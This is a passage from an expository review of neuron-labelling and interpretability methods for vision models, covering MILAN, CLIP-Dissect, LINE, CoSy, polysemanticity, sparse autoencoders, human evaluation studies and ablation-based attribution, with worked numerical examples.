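MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes free-form descriptions instead. Its training data came from about 20,000 neurons in seven models. For each neuron, three people looked at 15 strongly activating images, with the active regions highlighted, and described what the regions had in common. A captioning model learned from these descriptions to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the highlighted regions E. A language model learned p(d), the probability of that description for any neuron. MILAN picks the candidate with the highest value of

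log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "people" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, while "small lettering in the corner" has p(d | E) = 0.06 and p(d) = 0.0001. The captioning model alone would choose "people". With the second term, "people" scores −1.70 and the lettering description scores −0.97, so MILAN chooses the lettering.

MILAN's descriptions agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did, but MILAN sometimes mislabelled unfamiliar things. For example, it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. It also resorted to vague phrases such as "similar color patterns".

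*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human descriptions of neurons. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image in a collection. It then records the neuron's average activation on every image and picks the word whose scores best fit those activations. In practice, the comparison uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most.

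CLIP-Dissect takes less than four minutes to describe the neurons in five layers of a 50-layer network, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng tested its accuracy on the network's final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. Given the 1,000 class names to choose from, CLIP-Dissect picked the right one for 95 per cent of neurons. A simpler version that compared activations and word matches by cosine similarity was right for 15.9 per cent, probably because it gave too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

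CLIP-Dissect ignores where in an image a neuron is active, so it can confuse a feature with whatever usually surrounds it. It gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. For the same reason, it might label the smile classifier's tag detector "smile", since most portraits with tags show smiling people.

### LINE's propose-and-test loop

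All of these methods choose a label once and never test it. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each proposed label on the neuron and uses the result to propose a better one. It needs the neuron's activations but not the network's weights or gradients.

LINE begins by scoring 1,000 class names from ImageNet, a large photo dataset, using 50 photos of each class. The five highest-scoring names and five random ones go onto a scoreboard. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the top three concepts, and LINE scores this summary the same way. The highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label.

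For one neuron, the list of scored labels started with "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, the highest-scoring label came from the language model for 25 per cent of neurons and from the original class names for the rest.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by editing photos. Removing the volcano from a photo reduced the activation of a "volcano" neuron almost to zero. However, the editing software sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts, so a failed test did not always mean that the label was wrong.

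Because LINE rewards high average activation, it tends to find what a neuron responds to most strongly. It would probably label the channel from the earlier example "copyright tag", since that channel responds more strongly to tags than to visible teeth. The scoreboard might still list teeth, so a developer has good reason to read all of it.

### Testing a label with generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) can test labels from any of these methods. A text-to-image model generates pictures of the named concept, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photos. If the label is good, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more than the photos do.

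CoSy measures the difference between the neuron's activations on generated pictures and on control photos in two ways. If each generated picture is paired with each control photo, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. A useless label scores about 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the gap between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose four control photos give activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and three generated pictures give 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The generated picture has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. The average activation is 1 for the control photos and 3 for the generated pictures, and the standard deviation of the control activations is 0.82, so the MAD is 2.4.

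Kopf and colleagues validated the test on final-layer neurons in four networks. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49. MILAN's labels did little better than chance in hidden layers. This may be partly due to a limitation of the test, because an image generator cannot easily draw "white areas" or "nothing". Labels generally scored worse in earlier layers, where neurons tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words.

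Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy to compare LINE with three other methods on 100 neurons in each of six trained networks. INVERT picks the dataset label that best separates images with high activations from the rest. In DnD (Describe-and-Dissect), one model describes image crops that strongly activate the neuron, and a language model summarises the descriptions.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
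| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 |

A bug in DnD's published code lowered its scores on the transformers. LINE also has an advantage, since it searches for labels with the same image generator that CoSy uses to test them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

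### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

The channel that responds to tags and teeth shows how a label can fit the strongest activations and still be wrong. Of the 10,000 portraits, 1,000 activate it: 100 with a tag and, half as strongly, 900 with only visible teeth. Suppose also that 5,000 portraits, including all of these 1,000, show a face turned towards the camera. Three possible labels then compare as follows:

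| Label | Top nine photos that fit | Activating portraits that fit (%) | Fitting portraits that activate it (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | 9 | 10 | 100 | 0.55 |
| Copyright tag or visible teeth | 9 | 100 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Face turned towards the camera | 9 | 100 | 20 | 0.32 |

These labels fit the top nine photos equally well. But "copyright tag" does not apply to most of the portraits that activate the channel, and most portraits that fit "face turned towards the camera" do not activate it.

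Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined whether 18 common measures can detect these two errors. They treat every test as a comparison between two lists, one with the neuron's activation on each input and one recording whether the concept is present. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label (the third column above), and precision is the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron (the fourth). The broad label gets a perfect score on recall, and the narrow label does on precision.

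They turned this observation into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with a correct concept and deletes a random half of its labels, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds false labels until the total doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the measures clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

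Both of CoSy's measures failed the missing labels test, mainly because most concepts are rare. On real neurons, deleting half the labels noticeably lowered CoSy's form of AUC in only 53 per cent of cases and MAD in 60 per cent. Suppose a neuron responds equally to 10 photos out of 10,000 and not at all to the others. A label that covers only five of the 10 still has an AUC of 0.99975, because those five photos beat 9,990 of the 9,995 others and tie with the rest. The IoU, however, falls from 1 to 0.5.

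Generated images make this problem hard to avoid. CoSy treats every control photo as lacking the concept, although some may show it. A measure that is barely affected by missing labels can handle these mistakes, but for the same reason it barely penalizes labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest using generated images to measure precision and existing photos to measure recall separately.

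Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC and MAD fail these checks, so they also measured the correlation between each neuron's activations and SigLIP's score for how well the neuron's label matched each image. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for DnD and 0.024 for both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. DnD did better than LINE on both networks trained to recognise scenes. Given these low correlations, an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that a label predicts most of a neuron's behaviour.

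### Asking people about more than the top photos

Human studies have often had the same weakness as the top nine photos. Participants see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits, which measures only recall and can be misleading. In Oikarinen and Weng's own data, CLIP-Dissect's labels mostly fitted images from the top 0.1 per cent of activations, but many images from the top 1 and 5 per cent were only slightly related to them. When paid raters judged the 10 most activating images, they gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, but randomly chosen words still averaged 2.61.

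*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the correlation across all images. Paying three people to check every test photo would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample would be cheaper but uninformative for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 photos show a concept, a random sample of 90 will usually include none of them.

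They solved this with importance sampling, which picks the most informative photos more often and then corrects for the uneven selection. Photos are most informative when the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept are both far from average. Because they didn't know in advance which photos contained the concept, they used SigLIP to make a rough estimate. If the sampling gave each of the 50 tagged photos a 1 per cent chance of selection per draw, instead of 0.002 per cent, about 45 of the 90 photos drawn would contain tags. Each of these would count as only 0.002 of a photo in the calculation, which brings the estimated share of tagged photos back to 45 × 0.002 / 90, the correct 0.1 per cent. In their tests, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer photos than uniform sampling for the same error.

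Raters also made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1 per cent of photos and two raters both report seeing it, Bayes' rule gives only a 31 per cent chance that it is there, but a majority vote would count it as present. Using SigLIP's estimate for each photo as the starting probability, instead of 1 per cent for all, reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost of testing 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720.

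The labels came from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two networks. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.16, and INVERT, DnD and MAIA, a language-model agent that can run its own experiments on a neuron, each scored about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that DnD and MAIA, the two methods based on large language models, did no better than simpler ones because they focus on the strongest activations and their quality varies more.

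Two of the study's researchers had developed Linear Explanations, which uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and the study also used SigLIP to combine the ratings. This could have favoured Linear Explanations, but it still came first when the researchers left SigLIP out of that step. The study predates LINE, so there are no comparable human results for LINE.

### Explanation scores in vision-language models

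Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, applied automatic labelling to the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5. They call a neuron "visual" if it responds strongly to visual tokens but not to text. To label a visual neuron, they gave GPT-4o, a commercial vision-language model, five images that strongly activated it, with the active patches highlighted. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to "indoor settings or rooms" when given plain images, but correctly narrowed this to lamps when given highlighted ones.

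To test a label, they used a segmentation model that finds the part of an image matching a text description. The predicted activation is 1 for each visual token inside that part and 0 for the others. The explanation score is the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. For example, if the predictions for four tokens are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the real activations are 10, 0, 2, 0, the score is 0.49, because the neuron responds to only one of the two tokens inside the matching part and responds weakly to one outside it.

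Visual neurons scored 0.160 on average in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.148 in InternVL 2.5. A correlation of 0.16 means the label accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in activation between patches. Neurons that respond to text scored higher, at 0.240 and 0.194.

These scores are low even though the test favoured the labels. Xu and colleagues chose neurons that clearly belonged to one type and tested each one only on images from its top 20. When GPT-4o wrote the labels from five random images instead of strongly activating ones, the average score in LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 0.160 to 0.140.

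A low score doesn't always mean the label is wrong. The segmentation model may outline the wrong region, especially for a description such as "scenes depicting groups of people". Predictions of 0 or 1 also cannot capture differences in how strongly a neuron responds. Some neurons may have no short description that fits.

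## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Some neurons have no short description because they respond to several things that people see as unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example in Inception-V1, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody has found a shared property of cats and cars that would explain this.

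The channel in the smile classifier that responds to copyright tags and, more weakly, to visible teeth has the same problem. An activation of 2 on a new portrait could come from visible teeth or a faint tag. Switching the channel off would affect how the classifier handles both, so the result would not show whether the tag alone mattered.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists several studies that found neurons in vision models that respond to unrelated things. It also cites a 2013 study in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment suggests that single neurons are easier to interpret, since mixing AlexNet's channels removed most of the matches with human concepts.

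### Detecting polysemantic neurons

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to find these neurons automatically. For each channel in the later layers of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. CLIP turns the patches into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into two to five groups. The polysemanticity index is the product of three scores:

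index = S × Q × D

S is high if the groups are compact and far apart. Q is high if they match the class labels of the photos. D is high if each group fits one phrase clearly better than the next best phrase. The software compares each score with results from randomised data and rescales it so that 0.5 means no better than chance. A channel at chance on all three scores gets 0.125 overall, and one with 0.9 on each gets 0.73.

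The patches for one high-scoring channel were split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring channel responded consistently to dog faces. Channels in the last stage of the network generally scored higher than those in the previous stage.

The index is too unstable to show whether a particular neuron is polysemantic. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking of channels that correlated only 0.42 with the original, and D scores from two text encoders correlated only 0.21. The randomised data for S are also flawed, because Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors together. This leaves the distances between the vectors unchanged, so the comparison cannot show whether the groups are more distinct than chance would produce. A wheel detector could also get a high score if its patches divided neatly into bicycles and trucks, even though it detects only one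 thing.

### More concepts than neurons

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It proposes that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons could hold three concepts:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 |

The first neuron fires for dogs and cars, and the second for cars and grass. Dogs and cars need not have anything in common. They share a neuron because the network has too few neurons to represent each thing separately.

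A later layer can still recognise a car by reading both neurons. If it computes 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second, the result is 1 for a car, 0.8 for a dog and 0.6 for grass, so a threshold of 0.9 separates the car from the other two. But a dog on grass produces the activation (1, 1) and a result of 1.4, which exceeds the threshold even though there is no car. Superposition therefore works best when the concepts rarely appear together. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many directions that overlap much less than these.

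Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If the network stored only two concepts, in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), both neurons would respond to both concepts. But the directions are at right angles, so a later layer could separate the concepts perfectly. With or without superposition, some other set of directions would be better to interpret than the neurons.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photos. They grouped the layer's activations into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. The five photos that produced the highest activation along each direction resembled each other more than the top five photos for single neurons did.

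### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

Suppose a photo produces the activation (0.8, 0.6) in the example above. This could be one unit of car, or 0.8 units of dog plus 0.6 units of grass. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, but a penalty on the total number of units favours the car description, because its total is 1.0 rather than 1.4.

A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to a whole layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activation vector v into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, v̂. In the simplest version, training minimises

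loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. With λ = 0.1, the best description using only the car has a strength of 0.95 and a loss of 0.0975. The best one using the dog and the grass has strengths of 0.75 and 0.55 and a loss of 0.135. The car-only description has the lower loss, but the penalty has reduced the car's strength from 1 to 0.95, so the reconstruction is slightly wrong.

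The example supplies the three directions in advance, but a real autoencoder has to learn its directions from the activations of many images, without a list of concepts. The researcher chooses how many features it can learn, often several times the number of neurons. After training, someone has to work out what each feature represents.

The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to the wrong description. For the dog on grass, whose activation is (1, 1), the correct description has a total of 2. But 1.25 units of car plus 0.25 units of grass give the same activation with a total of 1.5, so the autoencoder would report a car that isn't in the image.

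Many newer versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the K strongest features and setting the rest to zero. Matryoshka autoencoders also require smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

### Scores for neurons and autoencoder features

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared CLIP's neurons with features that autoencoders had learned from the same layers. Their monosemanticity score measures the similarity of the images that activate a unit. A separate vision model turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's two activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a unit might have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three photos. If the first two photos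 have a similarity of 0.7 and the other pairs 0.1, the score is 0.59, because the first pair has by far the largest weight.

Every neuron in the layers tested scored about 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored at least 0.57, even when the autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had neurons. With 64 times as many features, the best score reached 1.00. Most features scored much lower. In the last layer, the features of a Matryoshka autoencoder with four times as many features as neurons averaged 0.23.

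The size of the gap between neurons and features depends on which vision model is used to measure similarity. With DINOv2, the averages in that comparison were 0.01 for neurons and 0.23 for features. With a smaller CLIP model, they were 0.48 and 0.62. Features scored higher with both models, but the scores can only be interpreted relative to the model that produced them.

The score may also penalise neurons for being active on most images. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on 10 dog photos and 0.5 on 990 assorted ones. It responds most strongly to dogs, but pairs of dog photos make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total weight, so the score mostly reflects how similar random photos are. This would explain why all the original neurons have almost the same score. Conversely, a feature that responds to only two nearly identical photos would score close to 1 without representing a useful concept.

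Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 photos that most activated each of two units and asking which set looked more focused on a single thing. Across 1,000 pairs of units, the majority chose the set from the higher-scoring unit 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was only 56 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 90 per cent for the largest differences. The score therefore captures how similar the top photos look to people, but a unit's weaker responses may not fit the same concept.

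They also tested whether features can influence a vision-language model's output. They added an autoencoder to LLaVA's vision encoder, set one feature to a high value in every visual token, and asked for a one-word description of a blank white image. On average, the similarity between the answer and the feature's top photos rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of photos and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs 0.283. Forcing a feature to be active can therefore steer the answer, but the test does not show how much the model relies on these features for ordinary photos.

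Zhou and colleagues ran a small pilot in 2026 with 100 random neurons and 100 random autoencoder features from DINOv3. Their diffusion method made four images for each neuron and feature, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features averaged 2.90. 74 of the features scored above the threshold of 2.5, compared with 28 of the neurons.

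The pilot's only rater was an AI model, which judged generated images instead of photos. In the main study, the four human raters' averages for this method ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, so scores depend heavily on the rater. The result suggests that features are easier to illustrate than neurons with this method, but it does not test whether anyone could use the illustrations to predict what a unit responds to.

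### The forced-choice task and its hidden clues

Tests had already shown that people's understanding of single neurons is limited. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models have more interpretable neurons. They used Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice task, in which people pick which of two new photos activates a neuron more.

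The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks. When participants saw photos as explanations, they answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

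In tests of two models, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task slightly harder by taking the two new photos from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead of the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply when the explanations were photos and fell almost to chance when they were optimised images. Participants had learned to recognise the extremes but knew much less about the rest of the neuron's behaviour.

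In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a more basic problem with the task. Participants see the images that activate the neuron most and those that activate it least. If the least-activating images show corn and one of the new photos does too, a participant can pick the other photo without knowing what the neuron detects.

To measure this effect, they replaced the photos that most activated each neuron with ones from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about the neuron, so participants should have scored close to 50 per cent. Participants were right in 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent of 1,840 trials for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

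The original study reported accuracies of 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses the ranking. However, the reversal depends on using subtraction, and a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain is about 57 per cent for both models. The control is good evidence that raw accuracies are not comparable between models, but weaker evidence that the transformer is more interpretable.

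Superposition makes such comparisons even harder. In a 2024 study of convolutional networks, Colin and colleagues compared neurons with directions from learned dictionaries. They concluded that testing only neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

### Pointing at features and describing them

The 2026 study therefore introduced two tasks that test autoencoder features instead of neurons. Colin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the final representation of each of six vision transformers, with ten times as many features as the representation had coordinates. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled photos. The other four were foundation models, which people adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions.

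The researchers used the same 559 photos for every model and selected the three features that mattered most to a classifier's prediction for each photo. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw an optimised image for the feature, nine photos that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where it was active in those photos.

In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photo where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on the percentile p of the clicked pixel in the photo's heat map, and on the percentile m at which the average heat-map value lies:

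score = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m
score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 94th percentile scores 0.9 and one at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks at random positions would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the average's percentile as a fraction, or 0.40 in this example. A participant who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object would also score well whenever the feature was on that object.

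In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP scored how well each description matched the active parts of the nine photos. Descriptions paired with the wrong features scored 0.19 on average. A language model also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the checks, leaving about 13,400 answers. The table shows the results, with the pointing scores multiplied by 100.

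| Model | Pointing | Match with photos | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on pointing and on both measures of description. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features were, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

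The size of ViT-B's lead is uncertain because it depends on how the heat maps are made. The pointing scores use RISE, a method that makes heat maps by masking random parts of the photo. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different heat-map method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model fell from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP.

### What predicted interpretability

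Colin and colleagues found that interpretability went with locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image. They measure it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x lists the heat-map values of n pixels, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with how well descriptions matched the photos and 0.82 with agreement between people.

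A feature that is active in only one small part of an image gives people something specific to look at. This may explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on pointing. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on single neurons and found no reliable relationship. Locality may therefore matter more for autoencoder features, or its effect may appear only in averages over whole models.

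The other predictor was whether a model groups things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more similar to a spider than to grass. On one dataset of human judgements, this correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures. On a second dataset, the correlations were weaker and not statistically significant. Agreement with people about finer distinctions, such as which butterflies look alike, did not predict interpretability.

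Accuracy at classifying images and at outlining objects did not significantly predict interpretability either, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely unrelated to capability. That conclusion seems too strong, because a real trade-off could easily go undetected in a sample of only six models. All six correlations between these two abilities and the three measures were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. The small sample also limits the positive findings, because locality and broad categories may simply tend to occur in the same models.

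Participants never saw neurons, so these results also cannot show whether ViT-B's neurons are easier to interpret than DINOv2's. The results compare combinations of a model and an autoencoder, and the autoencoder can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

The most direct objection is that the reconstruction is incomplete. Colin and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced 71 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' activations. The original model can still use the remaining 10 to 29 per cent, which does not appear in any feature. A small copyright tag that affects little of the activation could be missing from the dictionary even though the classifier depends on it.

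Making the features clearer tends to worsen this problem. Pach and colleagues varied K, the number of features that can be active at once:

| Active features (K) | Variation reproduced (%) | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9 | 0.07 |

An autoencoder that uses one feature at a time gets the best score but loses more than two thirds of the variation. The researcher has to choose a compromise, and the model does not determine which one is correct. Choosing the dictionary size involves a similar compromise. In the last layer of CLIP, increasing it from 4 to 64 times the number of neurons raised the best score but lowered the average from 0.23 to 0.13.

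The dictionaries are also unstable. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model, changing only the random starting point, and looked for matching features. Only 50 per cent of CLIP's features had a match, compared with 84 per cent of DINOv2's. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, which is fairly lenient. The dog and car directions in the two-neuron example would pass, with a similarity of 0.8, although overlaps that large are much less likely by chance in a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

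Instability does not seem to explain the human test results. When Colin and colleagues counted only features with a match, the pointing scores changed by at most 3.3 points, and both models trained on labels still ranked above the four foundation models. But a developer who finds a "copyright tag" feature should check whether it also appears in a second dictionary before treating it as part of the classifier.

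A feature that looks clear may still respond to several things. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one DINOv3 feature at increasing levels of activation. The images consistently showed a tennis ball at the highest levels, but at lower levels they showed green courts and line markings, often without a ball. "Tennis" might cover both, but someone who saw only the top images would probably call the feature a ball detector. Autoencoder features therefore need the same tests as neurons, across the whole activation range.

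Simple clustering is one alternative to sparse autoencoders, and the directions it found scored slightly better than those from an early sparse autoencoder on Klindt and colleagues' similarity index. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) presents another, which keeps the original neuron but splits it according to the circuits, or groups of connected units, that activate it. If one circuit detects cat faces and another detects car fronts, each becomes a separate feature. This ties the features to the network's own connections instead of a second network's reconstruction, but it requires a detailed analysis of each neuron.

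## Measuring how much a neuron contributes to a decision

A neuron that responds only to dogs may have no influence on the network's answer. To measure its influence, a researcher has to change its activation and rerun the network, or estimate the effect of that change.

### Ablation

Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network. To ablate a neuron, the researcher runs the network on an image with the neuron fixed at a replacement value, usually zero, the neuron's average over a set of images, or its value on another image. The researcher then measures the change in a class score or, over many images, in accuracy.

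Suppose a late layer of the smile classifier has one channel that detects faces, with activation h₁, and another that detects copyright tags, with activation h₂. The classifier answers "smiling" when this score is positive:

score = 0.05 · h₁ + 3 · h₂ − 1

A portrait with a tag has h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 0.8, so it scores 1.9. Across the dataset, the face channel averages 9 and the tag channel 0.4. A second portrait, which has no tag, gives 8 and 0. Replacing one channel at a time in the first portrait changes the score as follows:

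| Replacement value | Score after replacing the face channel | Score after replacing the tag channel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.85 | 0.7 |
| Value from the second portrait | 1.8 | −0.5 |

Although the face channel is more than 12 times as active as the tag channel, replacing its value never changes the answer. Replacing the tag channel's value changes the answer in two of three cases. The exception is the average, because 0.4 still has half the effect of a tag. A value from another tagged portrait would not change the score at all, so researchers who borrow values from other images need to try many of them or choose an image without the feature in question.

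### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two images to which the network gives different answers, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one. The researcher stores the activations from the clean image, then runs the network on the corrupted image with one activation replaced by its stored value. If the output moves towards the clean answer, that activation carries information that the network uses.

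*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the effect as

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. Dividing by Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted) gives the share of the lost performance that the patch restores. For the smile classifier, the score itself can serve as Δ. If the corrupted image is the same portrait without its tag, the score falls from 1.9 to −0.5. Patching the tag channel restores all of the difference, and patching the face channel restores none.

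The choice of corrupted image determines what the test measures. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* adds heavy noise to every visual token, which destroys information about the face as well as the tag. Removing only the tag measures how much a neuron contributes to the tag's effect on the decision.

The method also works on whole tokens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested a vision transformer trained to count objects. Copying an object's token from the middle layers of a run with two objects into a run with one object changed the answer from 1 to 2. The token covered only one object, so it must have already contained information about the total count.

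### Activation times gradient

Ablating each of the 36,864 MLP neurons in a 12-layer vision transformer requires 36,864 extra runs per image. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) used this approach to decide which channels to delete from a network to make it cheaper to run. For a neuron with activation a and a class score S, the estimated effect of setting the neuron to zero is

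S(a) − S(0) ≈ a · ∂S/∂a

In the smile example, this gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the face channel and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for the tag channel. Both values equal the zero-ablation results because the score is linear.

Activation times gradient can be a good estimate even in real networks, which are not linear. On 100 ImageNet photos, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) found that it had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured effect of ablating a filter, compared with 0.07 for activation alone. According to the paper, the first correlation is high partly because ablating filters one by one closely resembles computing a gradient.

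The estimate fails when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the tag channel contributed 3 · min(h₂, 0.5) to the score instead of 3 · h₂. At h₂ = 0.8, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient and the estimate are zero, but ablating the channel would lower the score by 1.5. *AtP* (2024), which studies language models, describes another failure, in which a neuron's direct effect and its effect through later layers cancel out in the gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reduces the error by also accounting for the score's curvature, but this would not help with the tag channel because the score is flat around 0.8. It is therefore safer to shortlist neurons with gradients and check them with ablation.

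### Whether class-selective neurons matter more

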